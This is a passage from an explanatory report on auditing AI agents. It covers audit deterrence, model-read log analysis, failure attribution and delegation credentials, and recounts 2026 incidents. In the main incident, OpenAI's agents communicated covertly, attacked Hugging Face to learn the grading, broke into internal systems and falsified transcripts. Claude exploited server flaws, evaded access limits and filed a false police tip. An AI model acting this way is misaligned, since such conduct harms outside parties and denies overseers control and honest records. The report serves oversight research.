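But if the agent can erase the evidence completely at a loss of 6, *d* is zero and the agent comes out 4 ahead, however large the penalty and however often the developer audits. The developer then has to make the evidence harder to erase or the violation less attractive. For example, if the agent earned 5 for stopping and reporting that it could not do the task, breaking the rule would gain it only 5 more, which is less than the 6 it would lose by erasing the evidence.

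Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions. Evidence of the violation must survive the agent's attempts to conceal it, the agent must not be able to find out in advance whether it will be audited, and the penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward.

The second condition matters most when audits are rare. Suppose the agent can find out whether the developer will audit its run, which lowers its payoff by 3, and breaks the rule only when there will be no audit. Its expected gain is 10 × (1 − *p*) − 3, which is positive unless *p*, the share of runs the developer audits, is at least 70%. A larger penalty makes no difference, because this agent never gets caught.

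More auditing can also make the results harder to interpret. It deters some agents, but those that still break the rules have more reason to hide it, so the audits may catch a smaller share of the remaining violations. A company that doubles its audits and finds fewer violations can't assume that its agents are behaving better.

Gans and Holden apply the model to the July incident and find that the evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it. They blame the other two conditions. The agents expected disqualification at worst, which would lose them only the credit for the task, and the developer had fixed the grading method in advance, so the agents had an incentive to learn about it.

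The model's main weakness is its assumption that agents weigh gains against penalties. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty need not change which action an agent prefers. Training with penalties might also teach an agent to avoid detection, since it would penalise only the violations that somebody found. They also note that concealment may use none of the agent's own resources if the agent does it on the developer's computers. The developer then can't rely on making concealment take more resources, and has to keep the evidence where the agent can't change it.

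## Finding the step that failed and who answers for it

An auditor with a complete and truthful record of every run still has to read those records. An email agent might finish 10,000 runs in a month, some with hundreds of steps, so auditors read a sample themselves and have a language model read the rest. When they find a violation, they look for the step that caused it, but finding that step doesn't show who is accountable for the violation.

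### What a test score leaves out

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that nobody should trust a test of an agent until someone has analysed the agent's logs. An agent can pass by finding the answer on a blog, or fail because the test never gave it a tool it needed. It can also do something dangerous on the way to the right answer.

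In the airline tasks of τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer under a company policy. An analysis of 13 agents' records on these tasks showed that half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had a reference answer that contradicted the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the agents' average chance of succeeding on a task in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

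The rise was that large partly because they started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, which made them more likely to notice faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. But they checked the tasks by hand, and another group had independently found many of the same faults. The records also showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy roughly four times as often as they did Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two agents scored about the same.

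Better tests would remove some of the need for this work, though designers can't foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. The models reading the logs also make mistakes, which is a more awkward problem. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising one behaviour in a record is far easier than carrying out the task, and that a close reading of a few logs is more useful than extra test runs. That is plausible in general, but an auditor has to measure whether a particular model reads logs well enough.

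### Sampling, model readers and human checks

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure that draws on practice at the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, METR and other organisations. The auditor decides what to find out from the logs, puts them into a searchable database and reads some in full. A random sample shows what ordinary runs look like. To find problems quickly, the auditor can instead pick runs that hit a limit, produced errors or finished suspiciously fast, which may mean the agent found a shortcut. The auditor can't use these hand-picked runs to estimate how common a problem is.

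In the guide's example, agents did worse than expected on hacking exercises, and in some records they refused to continue. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed some refusals because the agents phrased them in many ways. The researchers therefore wrote instructions for a model to read the records and sort them into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At first, this model sometimes began doing the exercise instead of grading the record. The guide also recommends making such a model quote the passage behind each verdict, which reduces false claims and lets a person check the verdict quickly.

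People then label a set of records, ideally without seeing the reader's verdicts, and the auditor compares their labels with those verdicts. The set has to include records that the reader did not flag, so that the auditor can find what it missed. In the example, the reader's verdicts matched the human labels 99% of the time. The researchers then widened one category after studying the results, and compared the new version with the same labelled set. Reusing the labelled set in this way can make a reader look better than it is, and Kirgis and colleagues advise keeping back some labelled records that nobody has used to refine the instructions. Altered records need a separate check, since model readers miss many of them.

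### Turning flags into a violation rate

Suppose a model reader flags 300 of the email agent's 10,000 runs. The violation rate is not 3%, because the reader misses some violations and wrongly flags some clean runs. The share of runs it flags is

*p* = *s* × *v* + *f* × (1 − *v*)

where *v* is the true violation rate, *s* is the share of violations that the reader catches and *f* is the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags. Solving for *v* gives

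*v* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since the 1970s, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' work. If the reader flags 3% of all runs, catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs, the estimated violation rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%.

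| | Violations | Clean runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 103 | 197 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 9,675 | 9,700 |
| Total | 128 | 9,872 | 10,000 |

Only about a third of the flags are correct, because clean runs greatly outnumber violations. A company that reported 300 violations would be reporting more than twice the true number. With these error rates, the raw count would instead be too low if more than about 9% of runs contained a violation.

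The two error rates come from records that people have labelled. Suppose they label 100 violations and 500 clean runs, and the reader flags 80 of the violations and 10 of the clean runs. That gives 80% and 2%, but ten wrong flags are too few to measure the second rate precisely. Lee and colleagues estimate the variance of the corrected rate as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *v*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *v*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²

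where *n* is the number of runs that the reader examined, *m*₀ the number of labelled clean runs and *m*₁ the number of labelled violations. Here the 95% interval runs from zero to about 2.9%, so the calculation can't even exclude a rate of zero. More than 90% of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about wrong flags. Labelling 2,000 clean runs, of which the reader flags 40, narrows the interval to about 0.4% to 2.2%. Labelling more violations would hardly help. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to find out which type of record deserves the extra labels.

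Finding 100 violations to label is also hard, because at a rate of 1.3%, people would have to read about 7,800 randomly chosen runs. The company could stage violations instead, but those might be easier to spot than real ones.

For a single month, an auditor can often do better by having people read all 300 flagged runs and a random 1,000 of the others. Suppose they confirm 103 of the flags and find three violations among the 1,000. Three in 1,000 scales to about 29 in all 9,700 unflagged runs, so the estimated total is 132, or 1.3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 1.9%. This takes 1,300 readings instead of 2,100, and the auditor doesn't have to assume that the reader will make the same mistakes on new records as on old ones.

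That assumption can fail badly when a company compares two agents. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined the reuse of a grader's error rates, measured on one model's answers, for another model's answers. On a set of biology questions, the grader's quality differed sharply between the two models, and a corrected comparison indicated with high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

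The same could happen to the email agent after an upgrade. Suppose the new version breaks the rules in 1.0% of runs, but its writing style makes the reader wrongly flag 3% of its clean runs. The reader would flag about 3.8% of all runs. Correcting that figure with the reader's old error rates would give 2.3%, and the company would conclude that the agent had become worse when it had in fact improved. Fiedler recommends measuring the reader's error rates separately on each model before relying on shared ones.

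An auditor who only wants to find every serious incident can worry less about wrong flags. For example, when checking whether an agent might have deleted a customer database, people can dismiss a hundred false alarms in an afternoon, but one missed deletion could be very harmful. The reader's instructions should then be broad, and the report should not present the number of flags as a rate.

### What counts as the cause

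Suppose one agent invents a figure at step 4 of a run. A second agent, whose job is to check figures, misses the error at step 6, and a third puts the figure into the final report at step 9. Researchers define the cause of such a failure in different ways, so they attribute it to different steps.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

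*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0

Here τ is the original run, τₜ is the same run with step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Under this definition, the agent that invented the figure is responsible for the failure. The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead choose the point at which failure became inevitable. They would blame the checker at step 6, because the run could still recover as long as a checker had the duty and the chance to catch the mistake. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three systems.

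Other researchers classify errors by type instead of looking for a single decisive step. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), Cemri and colleagues (2025) sort failures into 14 types, in a taxonomy that covers 1,642 records from seven frameworks. The types fall into three groups: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists incorrect verification among the types, and that label would fit the checker's mistake whichever agent erred first. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had people mark many types of error in 148 long records and tested whether models could find them.

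Each definition suits a different purpose. An engineer who wants fewer invented figures should start with step 4, while a manager who relies on the checker needs to know about step 6. But the auditor should choose the definition before reading the record, as with any other criterion.

### How well models find the failing step

The best early results on Who&When were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. No single method achieved both, because giving the model the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, while showing it one step at a time worked best for naming the step. On the short logs, which had at most ten steps, the step-by-step method found the right step only 15% of the time when the model did not know the correct answer to the task, compared with 19% for random guessing. On logs of more than about 90 steps, every method scored close to zero.

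People find the work hard too. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the 184 failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. For TraceElephant, the experts' first-round agreement on which step failed was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that models given identical inputs can also give different reasons for why a run failed.

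Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model specifically to find the failing step, and it did better on Who&When.

| Test | Step found | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 14.2% | Average over short and long logs, with and without the task's correct answer |
| Who&When, short logs, Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 42.9% | With the correct answer; 37.3% without it |
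| Who&When, long logs, Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 20.7% | The same with or without the correct answer |
| TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues | 11% | Best model's score for finding errors, not one decisive step |
| TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues | 33.3% | Full record, correct answer and the ability to rerun the system |

Claude Sonnet 4 did better than the specialised model on the short logs without the correct answer, finding 38.8% of the failed steps. The paper's results on the short logs contradict its abstract, which describes the accuracy of leading models as generally below 10%.

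The figures for TraceElephant and Who&When aren't directly comparable, because the failures and the definition of the cause both differ. Within TraceElephant, the model found the step in 30% of cases when it had the full record but no reruns, and in 17% when Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system. They also judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When were impossible to attribute reliably, because its logs contain only what the agents wrote and not what they were given to read. Incomplete records therefore explain part of the models' poor performance, and a company can fix its records without waiting for better models.

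All of these tests used older models, so current models may be more accurate. At the accuracies reported so far, a model's answer is a reasonable starting point for an investigation but far too unreliable to justify blaming anyone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise advises keeping people involved in this work. Models are more dependable over many failures than on a single one. In the hand-built system from Who&When, all three early methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, which is enough for engineers to decide which agent to repair first.

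### Replaying a run

A reader of a record can only estimate what would have happened if a step had gone differently. *DeFA* (2026) gives an example in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 outputs the resulting count. The method links these steps and uses a model to estimate whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. It identifies step 16 as the failure, which matches the human labels, but nobody reran the task with that step corrected to check.

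In a counterfactual replay, the auditor restores the system to its state just before a step, changes that step, and lets the run continue. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used this method to label the training data for *AgenTracer*. A model given the correct answer proposed a small correction to each step in turn, and the first step whose correction led to success was labeled the decisive error. The researchers also planted faults in successful runs, so they knew in advance which step caused the failure.

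Agents behave partly at random, and the published algorithm tries each step only once, so a rerun that succeeds by luck can lead it to identify the wrong step. Suppose each rerun has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck, and none of the proposed corrections helps. If the algorithm reruns the task once from each of the first five steps, the chance that at least one rerun succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

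The remedy is to run both versions repeatedly. If the original step leads to success in four of 20 reruns and the corrected step in 15 of 20, the auditor has good evidence that the step mattered. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) similarly has the model choose a step again and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. The paper tests this method only on artificial cases with a known cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) also argues in its title that real reruns are necessary.

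Some failures have two causes, each sufficient on its own. If the email agent opens the wrong customer's file at step 3 and attaches a confidential document at step 7, correcting either step alone still leaves a leak, so replaying the run with one correction at a time would not identify either step as a cause. *Causal Agent Replay* handles such interactions with Shapley values. These average a step's effect over the possible combinations of the other steps, so each mistake in this example would get half the blame.

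Replay also needs a safe copy of everything the agent touched, because the agent's actions have side effects and its tools may have changed since the original run. In TraceElephant, the researchers had working copies of the systems, but rerunning them raised accuracy in identifying the failed step by only three percentage points.

### Following a chain of delegation

Suppose an employee asks the email agent to send a statement to customer 4417. The agent asks a sub-agent to find the customer's address. The sub-agent calls a lookup tool, which sends a request to an outside service. The statement goes to customer 4471 instead. To find out where the number changed, the auditor needs evidence from every step.

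| Link | Evidence | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Employee to agent | The instruction as the employee typed it, and proof of who the employee was | Whether the employee gave the right number |
| Agent to sub-agent | The task as the agent sent it and as the sub-agent received it, and the permissions that came with it | Whether the number survived the hand-over, and whether the sub-agent gained powers that the agent lacked |
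| Sub-agent to tool | The call with its arguments, and the tool's version | Whether the sub-agent asked about the right customer |
| Tool to outside service | The request and the reply, preferably from both companies' logs | Whether the service answered the question it received |
| Agent to recipient | The email, any approval and the delivery receipt | What left the company, and who could have stopped it |

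If the sub-agent received 4417 and the tool received 4471, the sub-agent swapped the digits and the outside service didn't cause the error. If the log omits the tool call's arguments, the auditor can't tell whether the mistake came from the sub-agent, the tool or the service. The record that Shah and Kathrotia propose would help, because it names the component that acted and the party responsible at each hand-over, and keeps fingerprints of the inputs and outputs.

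The taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues comes from systems whose agents share a workspace, so it was not built for delegation between companies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies failures that arise only when agents work for different parties and hold private information. For example, the outside service's agent may do its job by withholding an address to protect a customer's privacy, but this makes the email agent fail. An auditor therefore has to establish whom each agent was working for before calling its behaviour a fault.

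### Delegation credentials and agent identifiers

Companies need a way to prove who authorised an agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or give an app limited access to their data without sharing a password. The agent would carry three linked credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a signed delegation token states what the user allows the agent to do.

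The employee's token might let the email agent read customer files and send statements until six o'clock. A service receiving a request can check the token's signature, limits and expiry time before acting, and keep the token as evidence. When the agent delegates, it should pass on only the permissions the sub-agent needs, in this case to look up one address. Shah and Kathrotia point out that software can check, without a language model, that a sub-agent's permissions are a subset of the delegating agent's.

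A valid token shows that the employee allowed a type of action, but not that the employee wanted this statement to go to customer 4471. If an attacker hides an instruction in a document and the agent follows it, the agent will use the employee's genuine token for the attacker's purpose, and the log will show proper authority at every step. A stolen token would also look genuine.

An agent identifier helps outsiders trace an agent to someone who can answer for it. The model's name is not enough, since thousands of companies may use the same model. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of a system, meaning a particular running copy, and attaching information such as its incident history. A person who received a harmful email could then report the instance that sent it, and its operator could find the right run.

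Identifiers work only if agents present them and others can't copy them, which requires signatures and an organisation to keep the register. Permanent identifiers also create a privacy risk, because websites could use them to follow everything a person's agent does. An operator could use a different identifier for each task and record the links between them in a restricted log that auditors could still check.

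### Permission to act and causing an outcome

An auditor should report permission and causation as separate findings. In the example of the misdirected statement, the company had permitted every action, but the sub-agent still caused the disclosure. The sub-agent was allowed to look up addresses, and the agent was allowed to send statements. Conversely, an agent that tries to send a forbidden draft breaks a rule but causes no disclosure if a filter blocks the draft.

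The third question, who must answer for the error, depends on people's duties. The sub-agent can't pay compensation or redesign the process. The colleague who approved the email may have had a duty to compare the name with the file, and the software's provider may have known that its agent sometimes swaps digits. In any case, the company that sent the statement will usually have to answer to the customer, and can then make a claim against its supplier under whatever contract they have.

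In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Whoever runs an agent can allow it to use the internet, but only the owner of a portal can allow it to enter the portal, so a delegation token from the person who set the task would not have made the access legitimate. An auditor would need the agent's instructions and tool calls from OpenAI, and the access logs from the portal, to establish how the agent got in and what it opened. An identifier in the agent's requests might have let the Australian authorities trace it themselves, if they had noticed the requests. But an agent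 that gets in through a security flaw may not have to show credentials.

The delay before the government found out needs its own investigation, because an analysis of the agent's run could not explain what people did after the breach. Investigators would need to establish when somebody at OpenAI first saw the breach, whom they told, and what rules the company had for notifying victims.

In 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to a firm that had relied on AI agents for its manufacturing documents. A warning letter lists violations the agency considers significant, but it is not a court judgment. For drug makers, federal regulations already state who must answer for these documents. A firm's quality control unit must approve or reject every procedure that could affect the product's quality. One person must prepare and sign the master record of how to make a drug,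 and a second must independently check and sign it. A firm can't delegate these duties to the AI agent that drafted the documents.

Suppose an agent writes the wrong temperature into such a record. Finding the step that introduced the error would help engineers repair the agent, but it would not show whether the firm complied. A firm that never had a qualified person check the document would have broken the rule even if every number in it were right. The auditor needs the agent's draft, the signed version, the changes between them, and evidence that the reviewer had the knowledge and time to check the document. If the log shows one person approving forty procedures in ten minutes, the signatures may be genuine, but the auditor has good reason to conclude that nobody read the documents.

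## An agent audit in practice: the inquiry into OpenAI's agents in 2026

In August 2026, three outside researchers used many of these methods to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

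In early July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They already had the answers, but believed that a grader would read their transcripts (the records of their runs) and reject any answer they got by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

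### The questions and the terms

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question and set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards.

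None of the seven questions set a criterion that OpenAI could meet or fail, so the inquiry was closer to an accident investigation than to an audit in the strict sense. Its terms also excluded the questions most likely to lead to a judgement about the company: how well its safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, how well it investigated and whether its planned remedies were adequate. The period under review left out two other serious episodes. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and between 13 and 19 July they broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

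The investigators could describe the scope and main terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis, which they estimate would have cost about $400,000.

### Collecting the evidence

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first visit they received about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. They later received about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full board. OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators could not tell how much of the agents' activity was missing.

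On the second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a larger set of transcripts, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. With about 1,300 transcripts in total, the investigators could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent, and 93 of them to the exact action.

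The investigators checked the transcripts against a second record, the message board. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts include a bit over 90% of it. With samples of 100, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 94.6% to almost 100% for the first figure and from about 86% to 97% for the second. The check can't detect agents that never wrote to the board, and some agents exchanged files through other services.

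The extra visits made the findings more certain and also changed them. The investigators learned that "PHASEONE" in the messages, which they had taken for a project stage, was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. On the third visit, they also discovered that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small and easy to spot, but they could not rule out larger ones that had left no trace. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, its answer about concealment would have omitted the falsification.

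The transcripts did not give the times of individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The order of the main events is therefore reliable, although the exact time of a particular action may not be.

The copy of the message board has a different weakness, which is that agents might have altered it. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over computers that ran the software store. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed, and they think agents are unlikely to have materially altered the copy. A ledger that the agents could not reach would have removed this doubt.

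### Reading the transcripts with AI

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model.

These AI analysts searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples of the work and found serious errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified transcripts. A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real.

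The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and had given the change an innocent-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

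Cotra said that the investigators don't believe the model deceived them but can't confirm this, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it depended so much on AI. Wijk and colleagues argue that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, which is surely right. But they did not publish measured miss rates for the 12 searches, so readers can't correct the counts for missed cases. Having a model from another developer repeat part of the reading would have reduced the risk that the AI analysts favoured copies of themselves.

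### Which answers are reliable

The answers to the seven questions vary in how well the evidence supports them.

| Question | Answer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | Strong, though a few agents on other models could be missing |
| What were their instructions? | To solve ExploitGym tasks using only the intended weakness | Strong |
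| What did they do? | Set up the main board on 8 July, broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and mostly stopped on 12 July | Strong for the order of events |
| How did they reason? | They often recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, mainly to learn about the scoring | Strong that many recognised it, weaker on their main motive |
| Did they hide their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people | Strong for the first part, weak for the second |
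| Did they work together? | Yes, on projects involving hundreds of agents | Strong, though nobody measured how much it helped |
| Did ExploitGym contribute? | Yes, because many tasks were impossible | Plausible, but untested |

The evidence on the agents' motives is weaker than the headline finding suggests. The analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' runs, so most of the agents probably wanted both. About 60% seemed to want the scoring information most, and about 30% the solutions or runs. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully and acknowledge that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. By contrast, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to look up solutions online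 as a primary driver of the incident.

The inquiry found that agents rarely tried to deceive people, but the analysts read the transcripts charitably and may have missed attempts, so it is safer to say that they found little evidence of deception. The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task is stronger, because some wrote this in their reasoning and then carried on. One agent, however, refused to join after concluding that the activity was malicious.

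The inquiry could not establish what caused the attack, because the investigators had no access to the internal model that ran 95% of the agents. OpenAI reports that before the incident its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). These tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board. The association is strong, but agents with easier tasks may have finished before they found the board. To test whether the unsolved tasks led to the attack, the investigators would have had to run the same model on solvable tasks and see whether it still looked for other agents and attacked outside systems. They would also have needed such experiments to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

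### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics argue that OpenAI had too much control for the inquiry to be called independent. The company chose the period, supplied the data, could redact the report and will decide whether to invite the investigators back. Critics say no other industry would call such an inquiry independent, and that OpenAI got good publicity for accepting outside scrutiny while avoiding most of it. Some want a neutral body with the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

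Their strongest argument is that the inquiry's scope was too narrow. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. OpenAI says one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. Outsiders would want to know why nobody had told those leaders, but the inquiry's terms did not let the investigators ask. The commentary *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that the public lacks the details to know what happened inside OpenAI before and after the attack, and may never get them.

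The investigators acknowledge that METR generally needs good relations with AI companies, and that a report OpenAI disliked could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They admit that these pressures affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where they noted it. One restriction was a limit of 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice, sharing more data at their request and letting them question nine researchers in some depth.

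OpenAI describes the inquiry as independent. On the same day it published its own technical report, which goes back to May, and it says that the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers helped validate its understanding. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the internal model either, and it made many of the redactions to protect intellectual property. Both are reasonable explanations for some of the inquiry's limits. But readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement that the missing passages were unimportant. OpenAI also could have run a few experiments on the internal model under the investigators' supervision.

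The inquiry was independent in that the investigators wrote their own conclusions and took no fee, but OpenAI had the final say on scope, access and publication. That control matters much more for any judgement of OpenAI than for the account of what the agents did, which rests on a nearly complete set of transcripts. The investigators did not comment on the company's conduct, but that does not mean they approved of it.

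### What METR had asked for

The day before the investigators agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents in which agents violate human intentions, and to have outsiders lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. METR's risk report in May had already documented 44 incidents at several companies.

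METR divides the questions for such an investigation into two groups. The first covers what happened, including the models and safeguards involved, the agents' reasoning, any deception or collusion, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The second covers the causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address those causes. Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI inquiry resemble questions on METR's list, all of them in the first group.

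A harmful action doesn't by itself prove that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes, so investigators need to study what caused it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that researchers who have looked more closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Some agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, so the investigators in August could rule out simple ignorance in those cases, but they could not find out how training had produced agents that carried on anyway.

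| What METR asked for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the internal model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90% of the board's activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, as the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
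| For deeper inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI investigated the causes itself. It reports that agents increasingly probed hidden files and system settings during one training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication also became more common during such a run. OpenAI believes this communication began when agents generalised from training that taught them to work in teams. Both explanations are plausible, and both attribute the behaviour to OpenAI's own training, but the inquiry's investigators could not check them against the training data.

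They did not assess OpenAI's remedies either. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, and promises tighter security, more monitoring of models' reasoning and changes to training. METR later tested part of this work, reporting in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned behaviour and had found new vulnerabilities. An outside test is better evidence about a remedy than the company's plan, although this one covered only the monitoring.

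METR accepts that a narrow investigation can come first, to give the public basic facts quickly. The August inquiry did that well. A second stage would need access to the internal model and the training data, and the authority to examine OpenAI's own decisions.

### Anthropic's review of its own models

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own logs for similar cases. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's July announcement that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs had found three incidents involving six runs. That is at least one run in about 23,500, since the review may have missed others.

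Anthropic's second review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), was published on 9 October and describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world effects, and that it notified each agency and briefed the White House.

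It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot check most of the claims. Nobody outside Anthropic chose the questions or searched the logs, so the October review offers less assurance than the inquiry at OpenAI, although it covers more kinds of incident.

One case became easier to check because the Philadelphia police commented on it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model filled in a police tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police said the tip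 was dated 18 July and that they had flagged it as spam and never passed it on for investigation. Their account supports Anthropic's claim that the incident did little harm.

It is less clear whether the model broke a rule. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. An auditor who checked only for forbidden types of action might have passed the run. An auditor should also report that the instructions didn't rule out an obvious way to cause trouble on a live website.

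The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Other cases at both companies also went unnoticed, or did not reach the right people, for days or months.

| Case | Began | Detected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message boards used by OpenAI's agents | 12 May | Late May by one team; 19 July by a security alert that led to a wider investigation | About two weeks; nearly ten weeks |
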